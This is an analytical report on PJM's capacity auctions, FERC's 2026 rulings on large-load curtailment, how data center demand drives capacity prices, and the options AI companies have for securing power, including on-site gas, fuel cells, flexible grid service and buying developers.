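In 2026, PJM's capacity auctions were not attracting enough supply. In July, PJM's board announced emergency measures, including a one-time "backstop" auction for up to 6,831 MW of new capacity, the amount by which its latest regular auction had fallen short. Winners would receive contracts of up to 15 years and would have to start operating by the year that begins in June 2032. PJM would cap the average price at $555 per MW per day, or about $1.4 billion a year for the full amount.

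FERC found the auction's basic design reasonable on 29 September but suspended the auction for five months, until 28 February 2027. It was not satisfied with PJM's formula for dividing the cost among local utility areas, because the formula might miss new data centers already included in PJM's forecasts. It also questioned the rules for utilities that leave PJM and the collateral that retail suppliers would have to provide.

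PJM wanted $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt, which equals more than seven years of payments at the price cap. Small suppliers would find this much harder to provide than large ones. According to National Law Review, PJM planned to refile by 29 October, and FERC opened a separate case in which it could impose its own version if PJM did not fix the problems.

The auction would make it harder for one buyer to leave others without supply, because PJM would buy new capacity for the whole region. But PJM would buy less if data centers contracted for new capacity themselves. It also would not apply its usual checks on sellers that inflate their bids, which leaves the price cap as the main protection.

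All 13 governors in PJM's region have committed to directing the auction's costs to new data centers that neither obtain their own capacity nor agree to curtailment. The effect on existing plants depends on what counts as a data center's own capacity. If a state counted contracts with existing plants, hyperscalers could avoid the charge without adding supply.

### FERC's rejection of earlier curtailment

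In August 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve an Interim Resource Adequacy Service, which it intended to apply from June 2027. New data centers of 50 MW or more would have had to bring their own supply or accept earlier power cuts during a shortage. These cuts would have come before PJM used its emergency programs that pay other customers to reduce consumption.

Data centers would have received half the penalty rate in those programs for each hour of curtailment. They could have waived the payment in line with the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, according to Tom's Hardware. Waiving it would have saved other customers money but would not have changed which companies could buy existing supply.

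PJM lacks authority to disconnect individual sites, so it would have relied on utilities and states to carry out the cuts. It had recently tested a narrower version of the idea under a May 2026 Energy Department emergency order, which let it call on large loads with backup generators as a last resort before rolling blackouts.

PJM also planned, starting with the auction for 2029/2030, to stop buying capacity for new large loads that did not bring their own. This was the larger change because it would have removed those data centers from the region's shared pool of capacity.

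Reports differ on whether existing plants would have counted. Tom's Hardware refers to data centers that bring generation or "otherwise" secure supply. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, describes a requirement to "bring your own new capacity", meaning matching new generation. Howland's more specific description is probably right. If so, Google's contract for 2,700 MW from Constellation would not have protected its new data centers, though the 890 MW of uprates might have.

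FERC rejected the plan on 9 October, three days after Google and Constellation announced those contracts. It ruled that PJM had intruded on the states' authority by telling them and local utilities which customers to cut off and how to set rates. FERC also found that the plan might discriminate against new large loads. This matters for competition because the plan would have treated two identical data centers differently depending on when they opened and whether they had brought supply.

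The rejection keeps new data centers in the common pool, which reduces the value of reserving capacity in advance. A startup without a contract can still rely on capacity that PJM buys for everyone, although its demand may worsen the shortage for others. PJM's plan would have protected existing customers better but increased competition for the few sources of new supply that could come online quickly, such as uprates.

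FERC had also declined in March to rule that PJM may refuse service to large loads it cannot reliably supply. PJM's independent market monitor had asked for that ruling, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). FERC's decision similarly favors newcomers over existing customers.

### The registry and the states' role

FERC accepted PJM's registry of large loads, which PJM was due to launch on 12 October. Utilities have to report sites that use at least 50 MW. Under PJM's proposal, the registry would also record whether each site brings its own power supply, and PJM would share the information with states. The registry could help regulators notice when one company is accumulating power supply in a region, which they cannot easily do from confidential contracts.

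Under the November filing, PJM would also use the registry to set a baseline for each existing site, and any increase above that baseline would need a study. This would stop a company from expanding without PJM's knowledge, but it would protect the service that established data centers have. A newcomer would have no baseline and would have to apply for its entire demand.

States now have to decide which customers lose power first. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, Rosner thinks that once voluntary reductions run out, utilities should cut off data centers that do not serve critical functions before ordinary customers. He called on state regulators to set clear rules for this. A state that gave priority to data centers with contracts for existing plants could give them an advantage like the one PJM's rejected plan might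 have given to companies with new supply.

States also influence who can afford to connect. Virginia has ordered data center operators to pay for their own dedicated grid infrastructure. This protects other customers from those costs but does not reserve any power plant for the data centers. Where the local utility has a monopoly on retail sales, state regulators can review a deal that would commit an existing plant to one customer, even if FERC's rules would allow it.

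## Effects on prices and on the supply left for others

The price of capacity in PJM rose from $29 per MW per day in the auction for 2024/25 to $325 in the auction for 2028/29, and the last two auctions fell short of PJM's reliability target. New demand from data centers, slow construction of new plants, and the commitment of existing plants to particular buyers all contributed. Only the last of these is an effect of the contracts themselves, and so far it explains very little of the shortage.

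### How the auction sets one price

PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year and works out how much capacity would keep expected shortages to one day in ten years. It counts each plant at less than its full size, because plants break down, run short of fuel or depend on the weather. The reduced figure is called accredited capacity. An eight-hour battery, for example, counted for 70% of its size in the auction for 2027/28.

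Owners then offer their accredited capacity at a price. As in the energy market, PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains that PJM sets that price where supply meets a demand curve, which makes capacity more expensive when it is scarce. Supporters of a single price say it encourages owners to offer capacity at cost. If PJM paid each owner its own offer, owners would try to guess the highest accepted price and ask for slightly less.

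All sellers of capacity receive the same price, so a small increase in demand can raise the total cost a lot. Including data centers in the forecast for 2026/27 raised the amount of capacity PJM bought by 0.7%, or about 930 MW, but raised the total cost by 82%, or $7.3 billion. Most of that money went to existing plants. The increase was almost $8 million per additional megawatt for one year, while building a new gas plant costs up to $3 million per megawatt.

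The table gives the region-wide results from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and earlier auction reports. The reserve margin is the amount by which capacity exceeds forecast peak demand, counting each plant at its full capacity.

| Delivery year | Price ($ per MW per day) | Temporary price cap ($) | Reserve margin (target) | Surplus or shortfall (accredited MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
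| 2024/25 | 28.92 | None | 20.4% (17.7%) | Surplus |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | None | 18.5% (17.8%) | Surplus |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 329.17 | 18.9% (18.6%) | +139 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 333.44 | 14.9% (20.0%) | −6,517 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 325.00 | 14.7% (20.0%) | −6,831 |

The market monitor disagrees with PJM about 2026/27 and calculates a shortfall of about 210 MW, according to Utility Dive (2026). Either way, supply and demand were almost in balance that year. The later shortfalls mean that PJM will have smaller reserves and a higher risk of blackouts, though blackouts are not certain.

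The temporary cap came out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. PJM estimates that without the cap, the latest price would have been $555 in most of the region and $777 around Chicago. It estimates that the total cost would have been $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion.

When the price is at its cap and supply is still short, a rich company cannot outbid a startup for capacity in the auction. Rules then determine who loses power first.

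### What caused the shortfall

The forecast for 2028/29 included 21,470 MW of data center demand, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor. PJM needed 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of forecast demand, so these data centers required about 20,200 MW of capacity. Without them, the same supply would have left PJM with a surplus of roughly 13,400 MW. The real surplus would probably have been smaller, because low prices would have led some owners to close plants.

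Supply hardly responded to the higher prices. New plants and uprates contributed 525 MW to the latest auction, or 0.4% of the capacity PJM bought. In PJM's simulation without the cap, a 71% higher price brought in just 77 MW more. PJM based that simulation on the offers it had received, and owners might have offered more if they had expected a higher price. But the auction took place 23 months before the delivery year, which is too late to start building most power plants.

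Lahvis and colleagues cite research that found new gas projects in PJM waited an average of 7.4 years between applying for a grid connection and getting an agreement. The cost of building a gas plant has also risen, from about $1.1 million per megawatt in a 2022 estimate to as much as $3 million. Investors must decide whether to spend that money when the auction guarantees them a price for only one year and nobody knows how many data centers will open.

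Long-term contracts for new plants and uprates could help with this problem, and PJM's planned backstop auction would offer them.

There is little sign that hyperscalers' contracts have taken existing capacity out of PJM's supply. Accredited nuclear capacity was 30,549 MW in the results for 2025/26 and 30,678 MW in those for 2028/29, including capacity from utilities that supply their own customers outside the auction. In July 2026, owners offered all but 279 MW of the capacity they were required to offer. Talen gave up 148 MW of capacity rights for the Susquehanna data center, equal to about 2% of the latest shortfall.

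These results cover only contracts signed before July 2026, when hyperscalers had secured only about 6% of the nuclear fleet's existing output nationwide. The effect could be much larger if owners began taking whole reactors out of the auction.

### A reactor that leaves the common supply

Suppose a region has 10,000 MW of accredited capacity and a peak demand of 10,000 MW. PJM's ratio of required accredited capacity to peak demand is 0.94, so the region needs 9,400 MW and has 600 MW to spare. The ratio is below one because PJM plans for both peak demand and the hours with the highest risk of a shortage, which do not always coincide.

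One of the region's plants is a 1,000 MW reactor that counts for 950 MW. Its owner commits the entire output to a 1,000 MW data center next door, which has no right to grid power. The table compares a data center that was already a grid customer with a new one.

| Case | Accredited capacity left (MW) | Capacity needed (MW) | Balance (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 10,000 | 9,400 | +600 |
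| An existing grid customer moves to the reactor | 9,050 | 8,460 | +590 |
| A new data center opens at the reactor | 9,050 | 9,400 | −350 |
| A new data center opens on the grid | 10,000 | 10,340 | −340 |

When an existing customer moves, the region loses the reactor but no longer has to serve the customer, so the balance falls by only 10 MW. When the data center is new, the region loses the reactor and its demand stays the same, so the balance falls by 950 MW. The balance would have fallen by 940 MW if the same data center had connected to the grid, so new demand causes almost all of the shortage and colocation adds 10 MW.

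A power purchase agreement has even less effect. If the new data center connects to the grid, the balance is −340 MW whether it contracts for the reactor's output or buys from the market.

Colocation could help or hurt other customers, depending on how PJM rates the plant. If the reactor counted for only 900 MW, the region would be 300 MW short if the data center were at the reactor and 340 MW short if it were on the grid. If the data center reserved 500 MW of firm grid power for reactor outages, the region would need another 470 MW of capacity.

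The example leaves out transmission upgrades, such as those Susquehanna would have needed above 480 MW, and assumes that the data center would open at the same time in either case.

### The market monitor's estimate

Monitoring Analytics calculates how much data centers add to auction costs by rerunning each auction with their demand removed from the forecast and the other conditions unchanged. It attributes the difference in total cost between the real auction and the rerun to data centers.

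| Delivery year | Data center demand in forecast (MW) | Cost attributed to data centers | Share of auction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Across the four auctions, the cost attributed to data centers adds up to $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total. The attributed cost fell even as data center demand nearly tripled, partly because the cap stopped the price from rising further. Without the cap, data centers would have raised the cost of the 2027/28 auction by 283% instead of 66%, according to the monitor's figures, which Lahvis and colleagues cite.

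These estimates measure the effect of demand, so they would be the same if hyperscalers had bought all their electricity from the market and signed no long-term contracts.

One objection is that a shortage has several causes, and each can account for the same increase in price. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to both data centers and global supply chains. The monitor's own estimates show how such figures can overlap. The monitor attributed $4.4 billion of the 2025/26 auction's cost to a change in how PJM accredits plants, according to Utility Dive. Adding the $9.3 billion for data centers would leave just $1 billion for everything else, although the previous auction had cost $2.2 billion. The $9.3 billion is therefore an estimate of what removing data centers alone would have saved, and it cannot be added to estimates for other causes.

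Another objection is that customers may pay for forecast demand from data centers that never open. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 came from data centers that were still unbuilt.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents consumers, argues in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) that utilities' forecasts for PJM "massively overshoot", with the forecasts for PJM alone matching what others expect for the whole country. It notes that utilities had forecast 32 GW of new data center demand by 2028. At the office's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, building that much would cost $960 billion. A May 2026 JP Morgan analysis, cited in RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, found that more than 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction.

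PJM's forecasts of large loads have been too low in some areas and too high in others. In summer 2025, these loads were 14% above the forecast around Chicago and 12% above it in Dominion's area, while the predicted additions in three other areas did not appear. PJM also lowered its 2027/28 forecast after the auction for that year, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure*. The shortfall for 2028/29 would disappear if about 7,300 MW of the expected demand did not arrive. That is 44% of the data center demand that PJM added to its forecast beyond what its historical data already included.

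The monitor's $6.3 billion figure also overstates the extra cost to other customers if the data centers do open. Data centers account for about 13% of forecast peak demand for 2028/29. If they paid that share of the $16.4 billion, other customers would pay $14.3 billion, which is $4.2 billion more than the $10.1 billion in the rerun without data centers. That increase is two-thirds of the monitor's figure. Some customers would pay less than this calculation implies, because their suppliers own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

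Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, wants data centers to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts. He says this is the only way hyperscalers can keep their promise to protect other customers from higher prices, according to Utility Dive. His plan would also protect those customers from bad forecasts. But a startup might struggle to guarantee 15 years of payments, while in the common auction its supplier can buy capacity one year at a time.

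### Household bills

Capacity made up only 17% of PJM's wholesale power cost in the first half of 2026, while energy made up 64%. The total cost was $114.50 per MWh, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Energy accounted for about $23 of that $38 increase and capacity for $13. Average demand grew by only about 2.5%, so new consumption is unlikely to explain the whole rise in energy prices.

The monitor estimates that data centers added $10.48 per MWh to wholesale costs through capacity prices in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive. A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $105 more if its supplier passed on the full amount. The estimate leaves out any effect data centers had on energy and transmission costs, so their total effect on bills could be larger.

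Average bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17% to 20% in 2025. Lahvis and colleagues attribute the increase partly to capacity prices, but they do not say how much came from data centers. New Jersey is more exposed to these prices than some other states because its utilities buy their customers' power through competitive markets. Utilities that own enough plants to supply their customers can stay out of PJM's auction, which protects those customers from the auction price, but the customers still pay for the plants.

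A higher auction price also does not raise every bill by the same percentage. When the price rose 22% for 2026/27, PJM expected wholesale costs to rise only modestly in most areas and to fall in some. None of these figures isolates the effect of long-term contracts.

### Evidence that other buyers lost out

Manufacturers are paying much more for capacity. Peter Cavan of the energy company Unison Energy estimates in Utility Dive that an industrial customer with a demand of 10 MW paid about $6,000 a month in 2024 and will probably pay about $70,000 a month in 2028. That increase of nearly $770,000 a year could matter a great deal to a factory with thin margins.

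The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) blames forecasts of unbuilt data centers for most of the increase. It cites the monitor's finding that those forecasts raised capacity prices by 61% in the auction for 2027/28, while existing data centers raised them by 4%. The complaint is about price, and it does not show that a hyperscaler's contract prevented a manufacturer from getting electricity.

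PJM's auction makes that kind of exclusion unlikely for existing customers. Their suppliers pay for capacity from the common pool, and a hyperscaler cannot buy a factory's share by offering more. Smaller AI companies are more vulnerable when they need a new grid connection or want a long-term contract with a plant. They may face long waits and demands for collateral, but both can happen even if no rival has bought up the supply.

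Walmart and the cooperatives buying from Palisades got long-term nuclear contracts, so hyperscalers have not closed the market to everyone else. However, a startup with weak credit might not be able to get such a contract.

To show that contracts shut out a competitor, one would need to identify a company that tried to buy a plant's output, lost it to a hyperscaler, and could not find another supply in time. Auction results cannot show this, because the evidence would be in private negotiations that neither the plant's owner nor the winning buyer has much reason to disclose.

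## Ways to get power without an existing plant or a firm grid connection

A company that can't buy an existing plant's output or get a firm grid connection can generate its own power, accept interruptions to its grid power, or build somewhere else. Gas is the only on-site power source already working at large scale, and smaller gas equipment usually starts running within two years, about as long as a data center takes to build. But developers have announced far more on-site generation than they have built. A rich company can also reserve turbines, fuel and sites ahead of its rivals, much as it can reserve a reactor's output.

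### The options compared

Most of the costs below come from *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026) by the investment bank Lazard, which spreads the unsubsidized cost of building and running a plant over its lifetime output. The times for gas equipment and fuel cells come from Enverus, an energy data company. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis of permits and satellite images, counts 1,990 MW of on-site generation at US data centers in mid-2026, all from gas turbines.

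| Option | Cost ($ per MWh) | Time to first power | Built so far for US data centers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site engines and small turbines | About 65 plus maintenance (illustrative) | 18–24 months | 1,990 MW | Air permits and gas supply |
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | 51–129 | Up to 80 months | None on site | Turbine shortage |
| Fuel cells | Not public | 18–24 months | None of the 1,990 MW | Gas supply |
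| Solar with batteries | 61–156 | Relatively short | None of the 1,990 MW | Nights and cloudy weeks |
| New reactors | 175–255 (large), about 214 (small) | About 2030 or later | None | Licensing, fuel and delays |
| Flexible grid service | Market price plus lost computing | Depends on the local connection | Trials | Deep cuts and local lines |
| Another region | Local price | Depends on the local queue | Many sites | Competing requests |

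The $65 estimate starts from a forecast by E3 (2026), an energy consultancy, that a simple gas turbine plant will cost about $1,700 per kW to build in 2030. If the owner pays 12% of that each year and the plant runs at 90% of its maximum output, construction adds $26 per MWh. Spare units raise this to about $32, since Enverus expects sites to install 24% more generation than they need. Fuel adds $33 at Lazard's gas price. Lazard's figure for gas plants that run only at peak times is much higher, at $144 to $276, because they spread their cost over few hours.

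As at Susquehanna, a delay would cost an AI company far more than expensive power would. Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per MW a year. A one-year delay would forfeit that $11.6 million per MW, while paying an extra $100 per MWh for power would cost about $0.8 million per MW a year.

### Gas turbines and engines

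The first large test was xAI's Colossus, where the company began bringing in mobile gas generators in June 2024 and powered its first cluster of accelerators in early September. In Virginia, the local utility told Vantage Data Centers that it could not connect a site for many years. Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines and has run the site entirely on them since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The 132 MW site is small compared with Colossus, but it shows that a company can open a data center in a crowded region without waiting for the utility.

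Few others have done it yet. Thomas identifies 59 projects with about 90 GW of planned on-site generation. About 2% of that capacity is operating and 1% is under construction, while 60% exists only as announcements or early plans. Thomas expects a total of 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending mostly on permits and construction. Enverus forecasts that on-site generation will supply 22.5 GW, or 36%, of new data center demand between 2026 and 2030. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor (2026), which tracks gas plants worldwide, says it has become almost impossible to tell serious proposals from "pie in the sky".

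Permits have caused some of the worst delays. Seven of the nine stages of Nebius's delivery to Microsoft depend on a 400 MW gas plant whose air permit has been hard to get. In Ohio, by contrast, a 2025 law created a 45-day approval process for on-site plants, with no public hearing. So a company that cannot get power in one state may have to move to another, even if it brings its own generators.

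### Fuel cells, and solar with batteries

Fuel cells produce electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning fuel. In November 2026 NTT DATA, a Japanese technology company, agreed to install 900 MW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy at several of its data centers around the world, with shipments starting in 2027. The companies did not announce a price, a full delivery schedule or how much of the equipment would go to the United States. The agreement shows that a buyer other than the largest hyperscalers can still order on-site power at scale, but NTT DATA has more than $30 billion in annual revenue, so the deal is weak evidence about whether a startup could do the same.

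Fuel cells emit less local air pollution than turbines, which should make permits easier to get, but most still need natural gas. Oracle and OpenAI plan to use 2.45 GW of Bloom's fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a data center site in New Mexico. The state blocked the pipeline that was meant to supply them, and Thomas now expects the project to miss its 2027 target.

Solar panels and batteries avoid the fuel problem, but Lazard's cost estimates for them are for plants that sell to the grid and do not have to produce around the clock. If a 100 MW data center depended on panels that produced power for eight hours a day, the panels would have to average 300 MW during those hours, and the batteries would have to store 1,600 MWh for the other sixteen, before losses. Short winter days would require more of both. Solar power can more easily save fuel at an on-site gas plant than replace the plant.

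### Who holds the turbine orders

A customer can reserve a turbine by paying a deposit for a slot in the manufacturer's production schedule. The customer later places a full order or gives up the slot, in which case it may lose the deposit. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, had firm orders and reservations for 122 GW of gas turbines in October 2026, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). It expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year. At an illustrative rate of 20 GW a year, 122 GW would take about six years to build.

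GE Vernova's total includes orders from utilities as well as data center companies, and it does not identify the buyers. Many of the public orders come from developers that supply hyperscalers and AI companies. Crusoe, which built OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ordered 29 GE Vernova turbines totaling nearly 1 GW. Its chief executive said it had "bought all the turbines we can get", and it then ordered 29 more from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold power equipment. VoltaGrid is supplying Oracle with 2.3 GW of gas engines. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, September 2026) counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power equipment.

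Reserving turbines is cheap compared with filling a data center with chips. Crusoe is paying Boom about $1 million per MW. If a manufacturer asked for a 10% deposit, a company could reserve 5,000 MW for $500 million. At the $30,000 per accelerator assumed earlier, enough chips to use that power would cost about $100 billion. A hyperscaler could easily afford to reserve more turbines than it needed, and a competitor might have to wait for a later slot.

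But 5,000 MW is only 4% of GE Vernova's orders, and other manufacturers have entered the market. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) argue that companies such as Bloom and the engine makers Bergen and Wärtsilä have made the turbine shortage "far easier" to overcome than many people feared. Martos says that the gas projects that get built are paying very high prices for turbines. Both can be true, because high prices attract new manufacturers. To block its rivals, a single company would have to reserve most of the engines, small turbines and fuel cells as well as the large turbines, and keep doing so as factories expanded.

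### Amazon's reported commitment at Fermi's site

A data center company can also rent land from a developer that already has turbines and permits. Fermi America is building such a site, Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas. In October 2025 Fermi America (2025) announced that seven leased turbines, totaling 157.5 MW, would start commercial operation in early 2026. By 30 September 2026 none of the company's own equipment was in service, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), which cites Fermi's quarterly filing. Fermi now expects its first power in mid-2027, more than a year late.

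It has nevertheless found a large customer. Fermi America's *Fermi Announces New Agreements with Investment-Grade Hyperscaler* (2026) describes a $200 million prepayment toward 600 MW, and another $15 million for early construction. The customer may also buy $90 million of steel and other building materials, much of which Fermi had already secured. The two companies have not yet signed a lease.

The next day the *Financial Times* identified the customer as Amazon, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Asianet Newsable's *FRMI Stock Clocks Best Day Ever After Report Names Amazon*. Fermi has not confirmed the name. Asianet Newsable's *FRMI Stock Jumps After Fermi Secures $200M Prepayment With ‘Unnamed Hyperscaler’* (2026) reports that Fermi confirmed later in November that it had received money under the prepayment agreement.

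Fermi expects to have up to 925 MW available in 2027, and the hyperscaler has reserved about two-thirds of it for roughly $333,000 per MW before agreeing on a lease. A smaller company, the AI cloud provider TensorWave, had signed a 15-year lease for 222 MW at the site in August. That lease depended on financing and guarantees, according to Fermi America's *Fermi Announces Binding Lease Agreement with TensorWave* (2026). The lease did not close by its 31 October deadline, and Fermi announced that it had been terminated at the same time as it announced the hyperscaler's commitment.

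This is close to the evidence needed to show that a hyperscaler had taken a smaller company's power supply. But TensorWave may have lost the lease because it could not complete its financing, and nobody has shown that the hyperscaler's offer caused the termination. Fermi would also still have 325 MW available in 2027 if it met its schedule. The case does show that a buyer has an advantage when it can pay $200 million up front to a developer that needs cash.

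A company that came to Matador later might depend on a separate 2.6 GW plant that Hillcore Energy Capital plans to build there. Fermi America's *Fermi and Hillcore Energy Capital Announce 2.6 Gigawatt Power Strategic Alliance* (2026) gives a target of first power 24 months after the order to start construction. Even if that order came immediately, the plant would not produce power until late 2028. Fermi's air permits also face court challenges, which could delay the whole site.

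### New reactors and Meta's prepayment to Oklo

New reactors will arrive too late for a company that needs power before 2030. Fermi's filing puts the first of its four planned large reactors in 2034, two years later than originally planned. Smaller reactors should be quicker to build, but the first one at Darlington in Ontario, the furthest along in any Western country, will miss its October 2030 target and exceed its budget of C$7.7 billion.

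Buyers are already reserving power and fuel for reactors that are still being developed. Meta has prepaid for power from Oklo, which is still developing its first reactor and plans a 1.2 GW campus in Ohio. Oklo (2026) says the prepayment supports its purchase of high-assay low-enriched uranium, a more concentrated fuel than ordinary reactors use, from the supplier Centrus. Deliveries will begin in 2029 and provide enough fuel to run up to five reactors for several years. Oklo did not say how much Meta had paid.

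The money helps Centrus build new enrichment capacity, so Meta is adding to the fuel supply as well as reserving some of it. A rival developer might still have to wait if the first years of production are already sold. Centrus has $5.4 billion in contracts and commitments for fuel from its expansion, though these cover ordinary reactor fuel too.

Oklo also needs grid connections for some of its projects. PJM dropped Oklo's 750 MW project in Virginia from its current round of connection studies, and FERC refused to reinstate it in September 2026. Oklo said missing the round would delay the project by at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

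### Flexible grid service

A data center that accepts interruptions can also shorten its wait for a connection. Utilities build for the year's highest demand, which is about twice the average. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimates how much new demand the existing US grid could serve if new users accepted interruptions.

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 areas that account for 95% of US peak demand. For each area they treated the highest past summer and winter demand as a ceiling. They then added a constant new load and assumed that it would be cut whenever total demand exceeded the ceiling. The share of its energy that the new load loses in a year is:

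sum over all hours of max(0, existing demand + new load − ceiling) ÷ (new load × 8,760)

Suppose the ceiling is 10,000 MW and the new load is 500 MW. If existing demand is 9,000 MW, the data center can run at full power. At 9,700 MW it has to cut 200 MW, and at 10,000 MW it has to stop drawing from the grid. Norris and colleagues increased the new load until the share of its energy lost to these cuts reached a chosen limit.

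| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load the grid could take (GW) | Average hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 |

The limits apply to energy, so a 0.25% cut affects about 1% of the hours in a year. In 88% of the affected hours, the new load would keep at least half its power. But the study left out transmission limits, and Norris and colleagues warn that it does not accurately estimate what the grid can connect. It also left out the reserves that grid operators hold above peak demand, and counting them would leave more room.

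Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, tested the idea with a model of power plants, batteries and transmission between 16 US regions. They kept the plants and batteries that existed in 2024 and placed new data centers wherever they would need the fewest cuts. In the model, the grid could take 50 GW of new data centers if they cut less than 0.1% of their energy use, over no more than 20 hours a year in any region. But in 14 of the 16 regions, the data centers had to cut more than 90% of their demand in at least one hour.

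Location makes a larger difference. When Johnson and colleagues put 49 GW of data centers where developers have announced them, the region that includes Virginia received about 13 GW instead of less than 4 GW. Data centers there faced more than 550 hours of cuts a year and lost about 2% of their energy. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the grid has room for about half of the 100 GW claimed by an industry alliance that includes Google and Nvidia.

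They call their estimates upper bounds because the model ignores transmission limits within each region. But they also assume that no region had spare capacity in 2024, which would make the estimates too low for any region that did.

The deep cuts would be less harmful to many AI companies than they sound. At the $11.6 million per MW a year that Microsoft is paying Nebius, shutting down completely for 20 hours would cost about $26,000 per MW, or 0.2% of annual revenue. Even losing 2% of a year's computing costs much less than opening a year late. A company that trains models could probably accept this, but one that serves users at all hours would need backup generators or spare computers elsewhere.

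A flexible customer still needs a substation, local lines, and a utility willing to offer the service. It can also face more cuts as others connect. In Johnson and colleagues' model, average hours of cuts rise from 16 a year with 50 GW of new load to 146 with 100 GW. If utilities gave earlier customers priority, the first companies to connect would take the most reliable flexible service, leaving later ones with more interruptions. Because FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan, states are left to decide much of the order in which customers are cut.

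### Other regions and countries

A company can also look for power in a less crowded region. Model training is easier to move than a user-facing service because it doesn't have to be near users. In Johnson and colleagues' model, the first 10 GW of new load needs no cuts, and 90% of it goes to California, Texas and part of the mountain West, where batteries can supply more power at the peak.

A company that moves to avoid one grid queue may join another. Other companies are also looking at Texas, where requests to connect large loads to the main grid rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW by November 2025, according to Thomas, although many are probably speculative. In central Ohio, the utility AEP stopped accepting new data centers from March 2023 to July 2025.

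Developers can also build abroad, but US limits on chip exports rule out some countries, and many others are short of power too. They have made few plans to generate power on site outside the United States. In March 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF counted about 114 GW of planned on-site gas generation at data centers worldwide, and almost 90% of the projects were in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

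### Buying the developer

A hyperscaler can also buy a company that develops power plants. Google's parent, Alphabet, bought Intersect, which builds data centers together with gas and renewable power plants. Alphabet paid $4.75 billion in cash and took on Intersect's debt, and the deal closed on 10 March 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power* (2026). The cash price is less than a quarter of what the chips for one 1 GW data center would cost at $30,000 per accelerator.

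When Alphabet bought Intersect, it got the company's staff and several gigawatts of projects in development or under construction. It did not get Intersect's operating plants in Texas or any of its California projects, according to Orrick's *Intersect to be Acquired by Alphabet for $4.75 Billion* (2025). Energy-Storage.news' *Google completes US$4.75 billion Intersect Power acquisition* reports that Intersect's shareholders moved its grid-connected power business into a separate company, IPX Power. The purchase therefore took no operating plant away from other customers.

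Owning a developer gives a company more control than a power contract does. Alphabet can decide where Intersect builds next and whether it works for anyone else, without negotiating each project. The projects Alphabet bought came from an existing partnership with Google, so rivals probably had little chance of getting them. But they lost the chance to hire an experienced team for their own sites when few developers have delivered on-site power.

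## When buying up supply keeps rivals out

A hyperscaler that paid for 1,000 MW of power and left it unused would spend about $701 million a year. That is less than 2% of a typical estimate of what it costs to build an AI data center of that size, so keeping power from a rival costs little compared with the data center it blocks. But the rival can also afford to pay many times the normal price for electricity. Economists call it foreclosure when a company deprives rivals of so much of an input that they can no longer compete effectively. Their theories suggest that buying up energy would rarely foreclose anyone, because unused energy returns to the market. Holding grid connections and sites in one region is more likely to foreclose rivals.

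### When a purchase takes something from rivals

Buying an input does not by itself take anything from competitors. Suppose a region's plants can supply 10,000 MW, one hyperscaler needs 1,000 MW and everyone else needs 8,500 MW. If the hyperscaler signs a contract for 1,000 MW, it removes equal amounts of supply and demand from the market, leaving 9,000 MW to meet the others' 8,500 MW of demand. If it signs for 2,000 MW and uses only half, the others have to compete for 8,000 MW, and some will go short.

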